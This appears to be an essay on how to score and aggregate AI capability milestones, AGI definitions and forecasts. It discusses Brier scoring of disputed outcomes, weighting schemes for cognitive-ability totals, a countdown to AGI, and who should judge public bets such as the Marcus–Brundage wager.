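When two contested milestones share a dispute, either both have been met or neither has. For example, both might depend on whether a person who checks the output has "helped", or on the same unpublished test. Disputes that have nothing in common are closer to independent. If an achievement can satisfy only one of two milestones, and the dispute is over which, then exactly one has been met.

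The expected total is 8 in each of the first three cases, so even a keeper with good probabilities could not use it to tell them apart. An average doesn't show how likely the total is to reach a threshold.

Half credit can also be unfair to the other side. If the bet needed nine milestones, half credit would turn a 25% chance of winning, or a 50% chance if both contested milestones must get the same verdict, into a certain loss. A bet with a threshold therefore needs a procedure that scores each contested milestone 0 or 1 before anyone adds up the total.

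### Forecasts with a disputed outcome

A forecast also needs a verdict before anyone can score it. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

In February 2023 a researcher at Rethink Priorities scored forecasts for 32 tasks from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. The scorer judged that AI had met 10 of these milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the survey's respondents had expected about 9. For each task the scorer used a forecast of 10%, 50% or 90%, usually rounding down to the nearest probability the survey had asked about.

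The scorer first gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, then changed two verdicts after readers challenged several. The milestone of beating the best *StarCraft II* players went from met to unmet, because DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten professionals but not the very best. The scorer also decided that AI could explain how a computer plays a game, on the rather thin evidence that ChatGPT could explain its moves in Scrabble and describe how another program might play a video game. The number of milestones met stayed at ten, but the Brier score rose to 0.21.

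The whole increase came from the milestone about explaining games. The *StarCraft* forecast was 50%, so its squared error is 0.25 under either verdict. The forecast for explaining games was 10%, and changing the verdict raised its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 forecasts, that adds 0.025 to the score.

There was a similar argument about the milestone of writing a high-school essay that would earn high marks. Counting Bing's new chatbot as having done this would have raised the forecasts' score to 0.24, hardly better than saying 50% every time. Even with that change, the forecasts still beat versions in which every date was 1.5 times sooner or later, which each scored 0.29.

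If the scorer had recorded the two changed verdicts as 0.5, the *StarCraft* forecast would have had no error, and the forecast about explaining games would have had an error of only 0.16.

| *StarCraft* | Explaining games | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Unmet | 0.188 |
| Unmet | Met | 0.213 |
| Half | Half | 0.184 |

The half-credit score is better than the forecasters could have achieved under any pair of definite verdicts. This is a general problem. For a forecast *f*,

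(*f* − 0.5)² = ½[*f*² + (1 − *f*)²] − 0.25.

Recording a disputed outcome as 0.5 always makes the squared error 0.25 smaller than the average of the squared errors under the two possible verdicts. A forecaster with many disputed outcomes will therefore look more accurate than one whose outcomes were clear, even if their forecasts were equally good. Scoring each forecast under both verdicts and reporting both scores or their average avoids this problem.

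The psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with related questions in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his study of forecasts by 284 experts. Experts whose predictions failed often argued that they were nearly right, because the event had almost happened or would happen later. To test whether such defences could rescue their records, Tetlock used "fuzzy-set" adjustments, which allowed outcomes between 0 and 1 and moved the recorded outcome towards the forecast when an expert had a plausible defence. He made separate "controversy" adjustments for disagreements about what had happened.

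Suppose an expert gave an 80% chance to an event that didn't happen. The squared error is 0.64. If the scorer accepts that the event nearly happened and records it as 0.25 instead of 0, the error falls to about 0.30. Adjustments like these narrowed the gap between Tetlock's better and worse groups of forecasters, but generally didn't close it unless they were very generous.

Such adjustments are only fair if they work in both directions. Tetlock found that experts were much more willing to say they had been almost right than to admit they had almost been wrong. Brundage's "barely false" forecast about a *StarCraft* tournament could reasonably earn some credit, because it missed by only one place. But if the program had barely made third place, the same rule should have taken some credit away.

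Half-point outcomes also change what a forecast means. Suppose a milestone will earn 1 if it is achieved, 0.5 if it is contested and 0 if it is unmet. To get the best Brier score on average, a forecaster should give the expected number of points, which is

P(achieved) + 0.5 × P(contested).

Three forecasters with quite different views could all give the same answer:

| P(achieved) | P(contested) | P(unmet) | Expected score |
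|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.5 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |

Anyone who read the last forecast as a 50% chance of success would misunderstand it, because the forecaster is certain the milestone will not be clearly achieved. Asking for a separate probability for each status prevents this, and readers can still calculate the expected score.

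## Adding milestones up into a total

The example ledger of 20 milestones earns 12 points when each contested entry counts as half, which makes 60%. That looks like a measurement of AI, but it depends just as much on the list. The keeper could change the percentage in an afternoon without any system getting better or worse:

| Change to the list | Points | Milestones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 20 | 60% |
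| Add ten frontier milestones | 12 | 30 | 40% |
| Split one achieved game into five | 16 | 24 | 67% |

Either change could be sensible. A list needs harder tasks once systems have met the easy ones, and five kinds of poker may be five different games. But totals from different lists shouldn't be compared as if the difference reflected a change in AI. Anyone who adds milestones should also continue to score the old list and report both totals in the headline, for example "12 of 20 on the 2026 list, 12 of 30 on the 2027 list".

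A simple percentage also gives every entry the same weight, so winning at checkers earns as much as performing surgery. One remedy is to group the entries by area and weight the areas equally. Suppose the 20 milestones divide like this:

| Area | Achieved | Contested | Frontier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 7 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Professional and creative work | 2 | 5 | 0 | 64% |
| Science | 0 | 1 | 2 | 17% |
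| Physical tasks | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0% |

The average of the four areas is 45%. Splitting a game into five no longer changes the total, because games already score 100%. Adding ten frontier milestones to the physical tasks doesn't change it either, because no physical task has earned a point. But someone has to decide how to divide the milestones into areas. If the keeper merged science with physical tasks, the average of the three remaining areas would be 58%.

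### Ten abilities worth 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its scoring areas from psychology. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten abilities, following the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. The ten abilities don't include physical skills. Each ability is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

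The ten abilities are split into narrower ones, each with a share of the 10%. These are the scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Culture (1 of 2) |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Finding rules from examples (2 of 4), adapting to feedback (0 of 1) |
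| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Sounds (0 of 2), images (1 of 4), combining the senses (1 of 2) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Fluency (4 of 6), avoiding made-up facts (0 of 4) |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Perception (2 of 4), making images (2 of 3), reasoning (0 of 2), scanning (0 of 1) |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Voice (2 of 3), speech sounds, rhythm and music (0 of 1 each) |
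| Speed | 3% | 3% | Seven of ten speed tests |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

The weights are equal only at the top level. Retrieval fluency, which includes tasks such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible, is worth six points, while planning is worth one.

GPT-5 got no credit for visual reasoning, although *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that it scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark where people average 88.9%. Khoja also co-wrote the definition. The two results are compatible because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, not datasets, and usually treat a good score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They expect people to grade systems by hand and accept that different graders may reach different totals, so a one-point difference between two graders means little.

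The 57% score is also for a model from August 2025. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from that November, also used the scores in the original tables. There appears to be no official score for any 2026 model.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, points out an advantage of taking the areas from an existing theory: the list was fixed before anyone saw a system's results, so a system can't pass by doing well in a few favourable areas. The paper also separates the theory from later choices about how to adapt the tests and weight the results.

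One of those later choices was to list long-term storage and retrieval separately in the AI version, though the human theory treats them as a single broad ability. Together they make up 20% of the total. If they counted together as one of nine equally weighted abilities, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61%, for the same reason that splitting a game changed the example ledger.

Reynolds (*From Checklists to Clusters*, 2025) objects to equal weights because they let a system that can't learn anything new score no worse than one that is merely slow. He suggests giving more central abilities more weight, based on evidence of how closely each is tied to general intelligence in people and on judgements about which abilities depend on which. His illustrative weights include 14% for reasoning, 13% for mathematics, 7% for memory storage and 6% for speed.

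With those weights, GPT-5 would score about 64%. Oddly, memory storage now counts for less than before, even though the argument began with the importance of memory. This is because the weights rely mainly on human data, and human test scores may be a poor guide to a system with no lasting memory. Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point and recommends publishing the equal-weight total beside the alternative. This is good advice, because readers can then see how much the weights change the total.

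He also complains that a single test can't show whether an ability lasts. If a model scored 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, a total based on today's score would be misleading however it was weighted.

### Whether one ability can make up for another

As with other broad tests, a system can have a high average and still be weak in one area. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storing memories as having a form of amnesia. But if ten equally weighted abilities average more than 95%, each must be above 50%, because full marks on the other nine contribute only 90 points. This makes 95% a more informative threshold than 90%. Khoja chose it for his forecast, giving a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028.

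Below that level, the method of averaging matters a great deal. Compare a system that scores 0.6 on all ten abilities with one that scores 1 on six and 0 on four:

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities at 0.6 | 60% | 60% |
| Six at 1, four at 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Six at 1, four at 0.05 | 62% | 30% |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero.

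Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places both means on one scale. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalised mean is

M_p = [(*s*₁^p + *s*₂^p + … + *s*ₙ^p) / *n*]^(1/p).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the score of the weakest ability. Fourati averages the results over the range from −1 to 1 and calls this the area under the curve.

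| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(The 58% is one point above the figure in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*.)

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero rather than 16%. Fourati replaced each zero with one millionth so that a single zero would not make the whole mean zero. With the current ability scores, that choice gives GPT-5 about 15%. One billionth would give about 8%, and one hundredth about 39%. No test of memory could distinguish a millionth from a billionth, so the figure for *p* = 0 has little meaning. The average over the range depends much less on which very small number is used, and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

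Fourati argues for his measure by noting that its scores are close to the models' results on other benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 24% on his measure and about 10% or 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version. GPT-4 scores 7% on his measure and 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and someone could make either benchmark harder or easier without changing how balanced the models are.

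The argument for the geometric mean is that a "general" system must combine abilities, because many jobs require several at once. An assistant that forgets everything overnight can't learn a job, however good it is at mathematics. The ordinary mean would keep rising if developers improved only what their models already did well, and it would rise only slightly if they fixed the worst gap. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30%, its ordinary mean would go from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would go from 0 to 54%.

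One argument against the geometric mean is that abilities are often useful alone. Someone who needs a proof checked doesn't care whether the system can keep a beat. A deaf adult with full marks in the other nine abilities would score 90% by the ordinary mean and zero by the geometric mean, and zero is the wrong score for that person's general intelligence. The geometric mean also makes the total depend more on the scores that are hardest to measure. In the table above, raising the four weak abilities from 0.05 to 0.10 would add two points to the ordinary mean and about ten to the geometric mean.

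The total also depends on whether the strict rule applies to broad abilities or to the narrower ones within them. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning despite scoring zero for adapting to feedback, which is worth one point of the overall 100. When Fourati took a weighted geometric mean of the narrower abilities, that zero pulled the reasoning score down to 19%. Almost any system will score zero on something if its abilities are divided finely enough.

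A more sensible method would be to use an ordinary mean but require minimum scores for abilities that nothing else can replace. People would then argue about whether abilities such as memory or hearing are essential, rather than about how to average the scores.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes scoring a system separately on ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, without combining the scores into a total. Each score is the percentage of a sample of adults that the system beats. A system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend publishing the full profile of scores, not just the total.

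### A countdown that has reached 98%

Alan Thompson uses no formula for the total in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, which gives a percentage and a log of the events behind it. The figure was 94% in July 2025 and 98% in the update of 31 July 2026. Thompson defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average person, including in the physical world.

Some log entries raise the percentage, some repeat it and others are for information only. No published rule determines how many points an event adds.

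| Date | Event | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | DeepMind's Gato plays games, captions images and stacks blocks with a robot arm | 31% to 39% |
| July 2024 | DeepMind systems reach a silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 75% to 76% |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 does very well on reasoning and science tests | 76% to 81% |
| July 2025 | OpenAI and Google models reach a gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | Stays at 94% |
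| July 2026 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoid robots | 97% to 98% |

It is hard to find a principle that gives a point for a silver medal and nothing for a gold. Thompson explained in another entry that month that the countdown would not advance until AI had more abilities typical of an average person. That would justify giving no point for the gold, but it would also rule out the point for the silver, since average people don't win silver medals.

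The page has rough markers at 50%, 60% and 80%. The 50% marker concerns models that are helpful, honest and harmless, and the countdown reached it in June 2023 with relevant research on making models more truthful. The 80% marker requires a machine to enter a strange house and make a cup of coffee, a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. In September 2024 the log included a video of a robot apparently doing this, but only for information. The countdown passed 80% that month because of o1, an AI model without a robot body.

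The percentage never falls in the log. One entry, for GPT-4o in May 2024, is marked "Amended", but the log doesn't show the original version. A count of firsts has no reason to fall unless someone withdraws a claim, but a percentage of the way to a goal may also need to fall when people discover that the remaining work is harder than they thought. If the keeper never lowers the figure, all of that extra work has to fit into the last few points.

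The countdown rose by 25 points in 2023, 24 in 2024, 8 in 2025 and 2 in the first seven months of 2026. The smaller rises don't show that AI was slowing down, because a figure that starts a year at 96% can rise by at most 4 points. Readers who extrapolated the earlier figures projected that the countdown would reach 100% in January 2025, July 2025 or July 2026. It stood at 88%, 94% and 98% in those months.

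### The furniture test and the last 2%

Thompson describes the average person as able to assemble IKEA furniture. In his July 2026 entry, he writes that this test "remains open", because the robot screwed in a light bulb in only 36% of attempts. It unscrewed bulbs in 92% of attempts and picked objects up from the floor in 46%.

Judging by these rates, the last 2% could contain much of the work. Suppose a bookcase needs ten screws and the robot gets one attempt at each. If each attempt has an independent 36% chance of success, the robot will finish about one bookcase in 27,000. At 92% it will finish 43% of them, and at 99% about 90%. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again would do far better, and Gemini Robotics 2 can correct some failed steps. Still, the gap between sometimes completing a step and reliably assembling the whole bookcase is much larger than two points.

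In April 2026 Thompson wrote that the countdown still needed a breakthrough in continuous learning, the ability for which GPT-5 scored zero in *A Definition of AGI*. The remaining 2% now has to cover both this and the furniture test, and Thompson doesn't say how much each accounts for. A list of the tests passed and the two still open would be clearer than a percentage.

Thompson rejects the much lower scores in *A Definition of AGI*. In October 2025, when his countdown was at 95%, he wrote that the target should be an average person, that psychologists dispute the underlying theory, and that intelligence needs a body. He also called the authors biased, but that doesn't affect whether the scores are right. The choice of target is a fair disagreement and could explain part of the gap. But requiring a body makes his AGI harder to reach, at least for systems that are worse at physical tasks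 than at computer tasks, so his definition alone doesn't explain why his figure is so much higher.

### Measuring pace instead of distance

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project published a grading of the *AI 2027* scenario. Its total measures how fast AI is progressing compared with the scenario, so 100% would mean that events were on schedule, not that AGI had arrived. The overall pace in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace.

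The forecasters estimated a pace for each of 15 numerical predictions. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025, and the scenario predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that figure by October. Two months of predicted progress had taken about six, so on a simple calculation the pace was a third of that predicted. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

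As with any total, combining the 15 results meant deciding how much each should count. Seven of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. Across all 15, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. The forecasters instead averaged within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%.

Suppose seven predictions about computing are exactly on pace, and eight others, spread over three categories, are at half pace. The average prediction is then at 73%, but the average category is at 62.5%, because computing is only one category of four. The forecasters preferred to average categories because they consider computing power less central to AI progress than their other measures, and because they are most uncertain about what abilities a given amount of computing will produce. That is a good reason, and they published both results, of which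 the category average was less favorable to their own scenario.

The forecasters then used the pace to revise the scenario's dates. *AI 2027* has AI systems advancing from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted speed, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected growth in computing and staff to slow, their adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030. A percentage of milestones can't be used to revise dates this way because it doesn't account for time.

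Unlike the countdown, a measure of pace can fall and can go above 100%. But any fault in the scenario distorts it. The length of coding tasks grew at 104% of the pace the forecasters had intended, but at 66% of the pace in their faulty graph. The measure also leaves out the scenario's descriptive predictions, most of which the forecasters judged to be on schedule.

The result can also change when forecasters revise their estimates of the past. The scenario included estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI software research. By early 2026 the forecasters had lowered their estimate for early 2025, so their new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to the original one for the scenario's start. This was the main reason they graded the prediction as behind schedule.

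## Deciding who judges, and settling disputes

The forecasters who wrote *AI 2027* also graded it. They preferred the average that made their scenario look less accurate, but people who grade their own work won't always be so strict. Almost anyone who could decide whether a system has met a milestone has some reason to prefer one answer.

| Who decides | Who gains from which verdict | How a mistake gets corrected |
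|---|---|---|
| The ledger's author | An author who predicted fast progress gains from "achieved", and a sceptic gains from "unmet". | Readers object, and the author decides whether they are right. |
| The claimant | A company can gain customers and investors from "achieved". | Outsiders repeat the test, if the company has published enough. |
| A panel | It depends on who appoints and pays the panel. | The panel's rules may allow an appeal. Otherwise the verdict stands. |
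| A prediction platform | Users gain from the outcome they backed, and the person who wrote the question may be one of them. | Moderators may be able to reverse a verdict, but users may already have spent their winnings. |
| The two sides of a bet | Each side gains from one verdict. | A named arbiter rules, or one side concedes. |

Self-grading works best when a strict rule is already in place. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the latest State of AI Report graded its ten predictions from the year before as two hits, five partial successes and three misses. The report's policy is to grade a prediction on all its conditions, not just the easiest one. The modest grades are some evidence that this policy works.

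One of the report's nine new predictions is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Lee contrasts this with the definition used by a panel of forecasters and experts, in which AGI must outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. If the report's editor, the investor Nathan Benaich, picks a definition in late 2027, he will already know which definitions make his prediction true.

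People who judge their own questions can also limit what they stand to gain. *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* is a market on Manifold, a play-money prediction site. Its creator decided the outcome based on whether a single AI could do more than five tasks on a personal list. The creator promised to keep no more than a token sum in the market and to post the AI conversations if anyone asked.

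### Two gradings of Kurzweil's forecasts

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Ray Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions about 2009. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published grades from nine volunteers he recruited online.

| Kurzweil's grade | Predictions | Volunteers' grade | Assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 115 (78%) | True | 146 (27%) |
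| Essentially correct | 12 (8%) | Weakly true | 82 (15%) |
| Partially correct | 17 (12%) | Cannot decide | 58 (11%) |
| (No such grade) | | Weakly false | 73 (14%) |
| Wrong | 3 (2%) | False | 172 (32%) |

Kurzweil therefore put his success rate at 86%, counting the top two grades, while the volunteers' equivalent was 43%.

The two figures cover different sets of predictions. Armstrong divided the predictions for 2009 in one of Kurzweil's books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, into 172 statements. Most statements had several volunteer graders, so his percentages are shares of 531 assessments. One volunteer graded all 172 statements and so supplied nearly a third of the assessments.

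These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if Kurzweil graded his 147 predictions correctly and Armstrong's list added 25 more that were all false, the success rate would still be 74%. The grading scales and the graders' interests are more likely explanations. Three of Kurzweil's four grades were forms of "correct", so a doubtful case was likely to get one of them. Armstrong's scale had as many grades for failure as for success, and his volunteers had no reputation at stake.

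Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with new volunteers and Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, which did considerably worse.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

A bet gives the two sides opposite interests, so each has a reason to challenge a bad verdict. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published the terms of a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage bet that it would, and Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, bet that it would not.

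| Task | What the judges must settle |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and twists, and summarise it without inventing anything | What to accept when a film is ambiguous |
| Answer questions about new novels that go beyond the literal text | How many novels to use, and who writes the questions |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions | Which errors are "obvious" |
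| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | How many games amount to "almost any" |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | How many briefs a system has to write |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | How difficult the program should be |
| Write Pulitzer-level books with little or no human help | How to judge a book that has won nothing |
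| Write Oscar-level screenplays with little or no human help | How to judge a script that nobody has filmed |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries with little or no human help | Whether to wait and see if a discovery changes its field |
| Convert published proofs into a form that software can check | How much background reading to allow |

Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need experts, and four would test the best people alive. They left out physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, noticed that Brundage can't win unless AI manages at least one of the book, screenplay and discovery tasks, since the threshold allows only two failures.

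If Brundage loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to one Brundage chooses. Both men promised to donate their own amounts whoever wins, so the verdict determines only who picks the charities. Their reputations are probably the larger stake. In an ordinary wager, these stakes would make sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91%. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

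A panel that both sides accept will decide, and it has broad discretion and can take as many months as it needs. The judges can count a task that nobody has attempted if an existing system could have done it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This rule avoids Cotra's difficulty with the birthday party, where she couldn't tell whether anyone had tried, but it makes the verdict harder to reach because the judges must estimate what a system would have done.

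In the comments on Marcus and Brundage's post, a reader objected that the bet didn't require repeated success, so one lucky result might count. The objection is fair for the briefs and screenplays, but less so for the novels and code, where the task wording includes "reliably".

The proof test has the reverse problem. A clarification suggests testing the system on 20 papers and requiring it to succeed on all of them, but a system that could convert 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time. The clarification also gives the amount of background reading as "N [TBA]", so the bettors still had to choose a number.

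When asked about ambiguous films, Marcus said the judges would use their discretion. He added that he was not a judge but would accept an answer that set out considerations on each side. The judges could also use their discretion to deal with lucky results, if they decide how many briefs they want before seeing any.

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor checked Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor judged the forecast correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

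As of November 2026, the panel does not appear to have published a ruling, and the evidence since then is indirect. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness suggests that AI can learn some unfamiliar games, but Cotra found agents still weak at *Slay the Spire 2*. Software has verified proofs by AI agents, so the proof task looks achievable, although it requires converting other people's proofs. OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture was a major result, but calling it paradigm-shifting would be a stretch. A cautious scorer would mark the reading task as contested and the books and screenplays as unmet, and leave the bet open.

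### A bet that ended in concession

In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against rapid AI progress, after a post on the forum LessWrong gave AI a more than 30% chance of reaching "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones, and Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by January 2026. They also offered a version that ran until 2030, in which the other side would risk three dollars to win one.

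Four of the milestones were test results: more than 80% in every subject of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams; more than 90% on MATH; more than 80% on hard programming problems; and an Olympiad gold medal. The other three were an enormous training run, a robot that could wash dishes and put them away, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The odds didn't match the claim they were meant to challenge. A person who gave it a 30% chance could refuse both bets, because accepting them made sense only at a probability above 50% or 75%, depending on the bet. Barnett replied that the milestones were much easier than AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should expect AI to reach several of them.

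The rules for disputes were unusually specific. Barnett and Besiroglu set out how to estimate the cost of the training run, and where two price adjustments were possible, they promised to use the one that favoured the other side. Similarly, courts often interpret ambiguous contracts against whoever drafted them. The rule for the dishwashing robot was weaker. In a dispute, they would email the first author of the paper or video to ask whether the robot met the conditions. This would leave the decision to the claimant, and few engineers would want to report that their own robot had failed.

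Nobody had to send that email, because Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, and both paid. Barnett did not think he had lost yet, but he expected to, and he thought that if he did win, it would probably be on a technicality. One of the winners accepted the money but kept the option to return it if events went the other way.

Conceding a bet settles the debt, but it is only a forecast about the milestones. When Barnett conceded in March 2023, GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects, as the bet required. His concession was therefore not grounds for recording the milestone as achieved. The Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* depended on the milestones, not the concessions, so it was still open in 2025, with their chance at 8%. The concessions look right in hindsight, since the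 test milestones seem to have been met, though the robot and Tesla milestones remained unmet for longer.

### An image bet that one side claimed too early

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would soon follow complicated instructions. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each of five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was correct in every detail. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

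Three months later, Alexander tried Google's Imagen and announced that he had won. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), he conceded that the model had failed two prompts, but counted the cat, the llama and the basketball. Many readers disagreed. Edwin Chen, of the data-labelling company Surge AI, asked his staff to check, and they accepted only the cat.

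| Date | System | Grader | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A LessWrong user | 4 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

According to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's page *Edwin Chen*, Alexander withdrew his claim, apologised to Vitor and added the episode to a public list of his mistakes. This was a good correction, but it took an outsider to bring it about. Even with "correct in every particular" as the standard, graders could disagree over whether a round object was a bell or whether a ball was red or orange. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, the user marked four prompts as passes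 after looking at only four images for each.

Naming a person as the judge gives a clear answer, but forecasters then have to predict that person's verdict. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The page shows a community forecast of 90%, and the question resolved No. Users on other prediction markets had thought a win more likely than not, and some insulted Chen after his verdict. He had no known stake in the outcome, which made his verdict easier to trust, but users who disagreed with him about the llama image had no way to appeal.

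The rule also made it easy to win by luck. With ten tries at each scene, a model with only a 10% chance of success on each try would win the bet about 77% of the time. Alexander later accepted that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which he thought had got some scenes right by coincidence. ChatGPT 4o got all five scenes right on the first try, which was much better evidence of ability.

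In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had met the terms. He objected to the larger claim that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Alexander's post gives his objection some support, because 4o failed a harder prompt with a fox, a raven, a basketball and a newspaper. A ledger should record the five prompts as achieved and treat mastery of compositionality as a separate milestone.

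### Whether AGI has arrived

The broadest parity claim is that AGI has arrived, and the people making it often judge it themselves. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as putting himself "70 to 80% there". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had been achieved, but he had in mind an AI agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia. Both companies profit when people believe AI is powerful, and neither man's figure came from a published test.

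A more careful case appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.)

The researchers argue that general intelligence requires competence across many fields, with reasonable depth in each. They consider it unfair to demand that a machine be free of error or expert in every field, since no person is. Nor, in their view, does it have to think as people do or outperform them. People infer intelligence in each other from behaviour, and the researchers apply the same standard to AI, citing its success in Turing tests, Olympiad problems, examinations and helping with research. They also answer objections such as the lack of a body, the need for huge amounts of training data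 and the tendency to invent facts, which they think show that the intelligence is imperfect or different from ours, but not that it is missing.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that language models perform well on tests and have solved some open mathematical problems. They deny that this shows general intelligence, which they define as flexible and robust competence in unfamiliar situations. They argue that the models produce ever better statistical approximations of intelligent output. They also accuse Chen and his co-authors of changing the historical meaning of "AGI".

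The central disagreement is about how well success on known tasks predicts success on new ones. The critics are right that a long list of successes can't show that a system will handle new tasks if its developers had prepared for the tests. But calling the system a statistical approximation doesn't show that it will fail in new situations. Critics would need to test it on new tasks and find some where people succeed and the system doesn't.

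The historical argument is less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the original meaning was broadly stable for many years, but a survey about two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Older definitions also don't settle which definition a judge should use now.

Marcus has put in writing what would count against his view. He agreed with Brundage that success on eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, unless ten completely separate systems did them.

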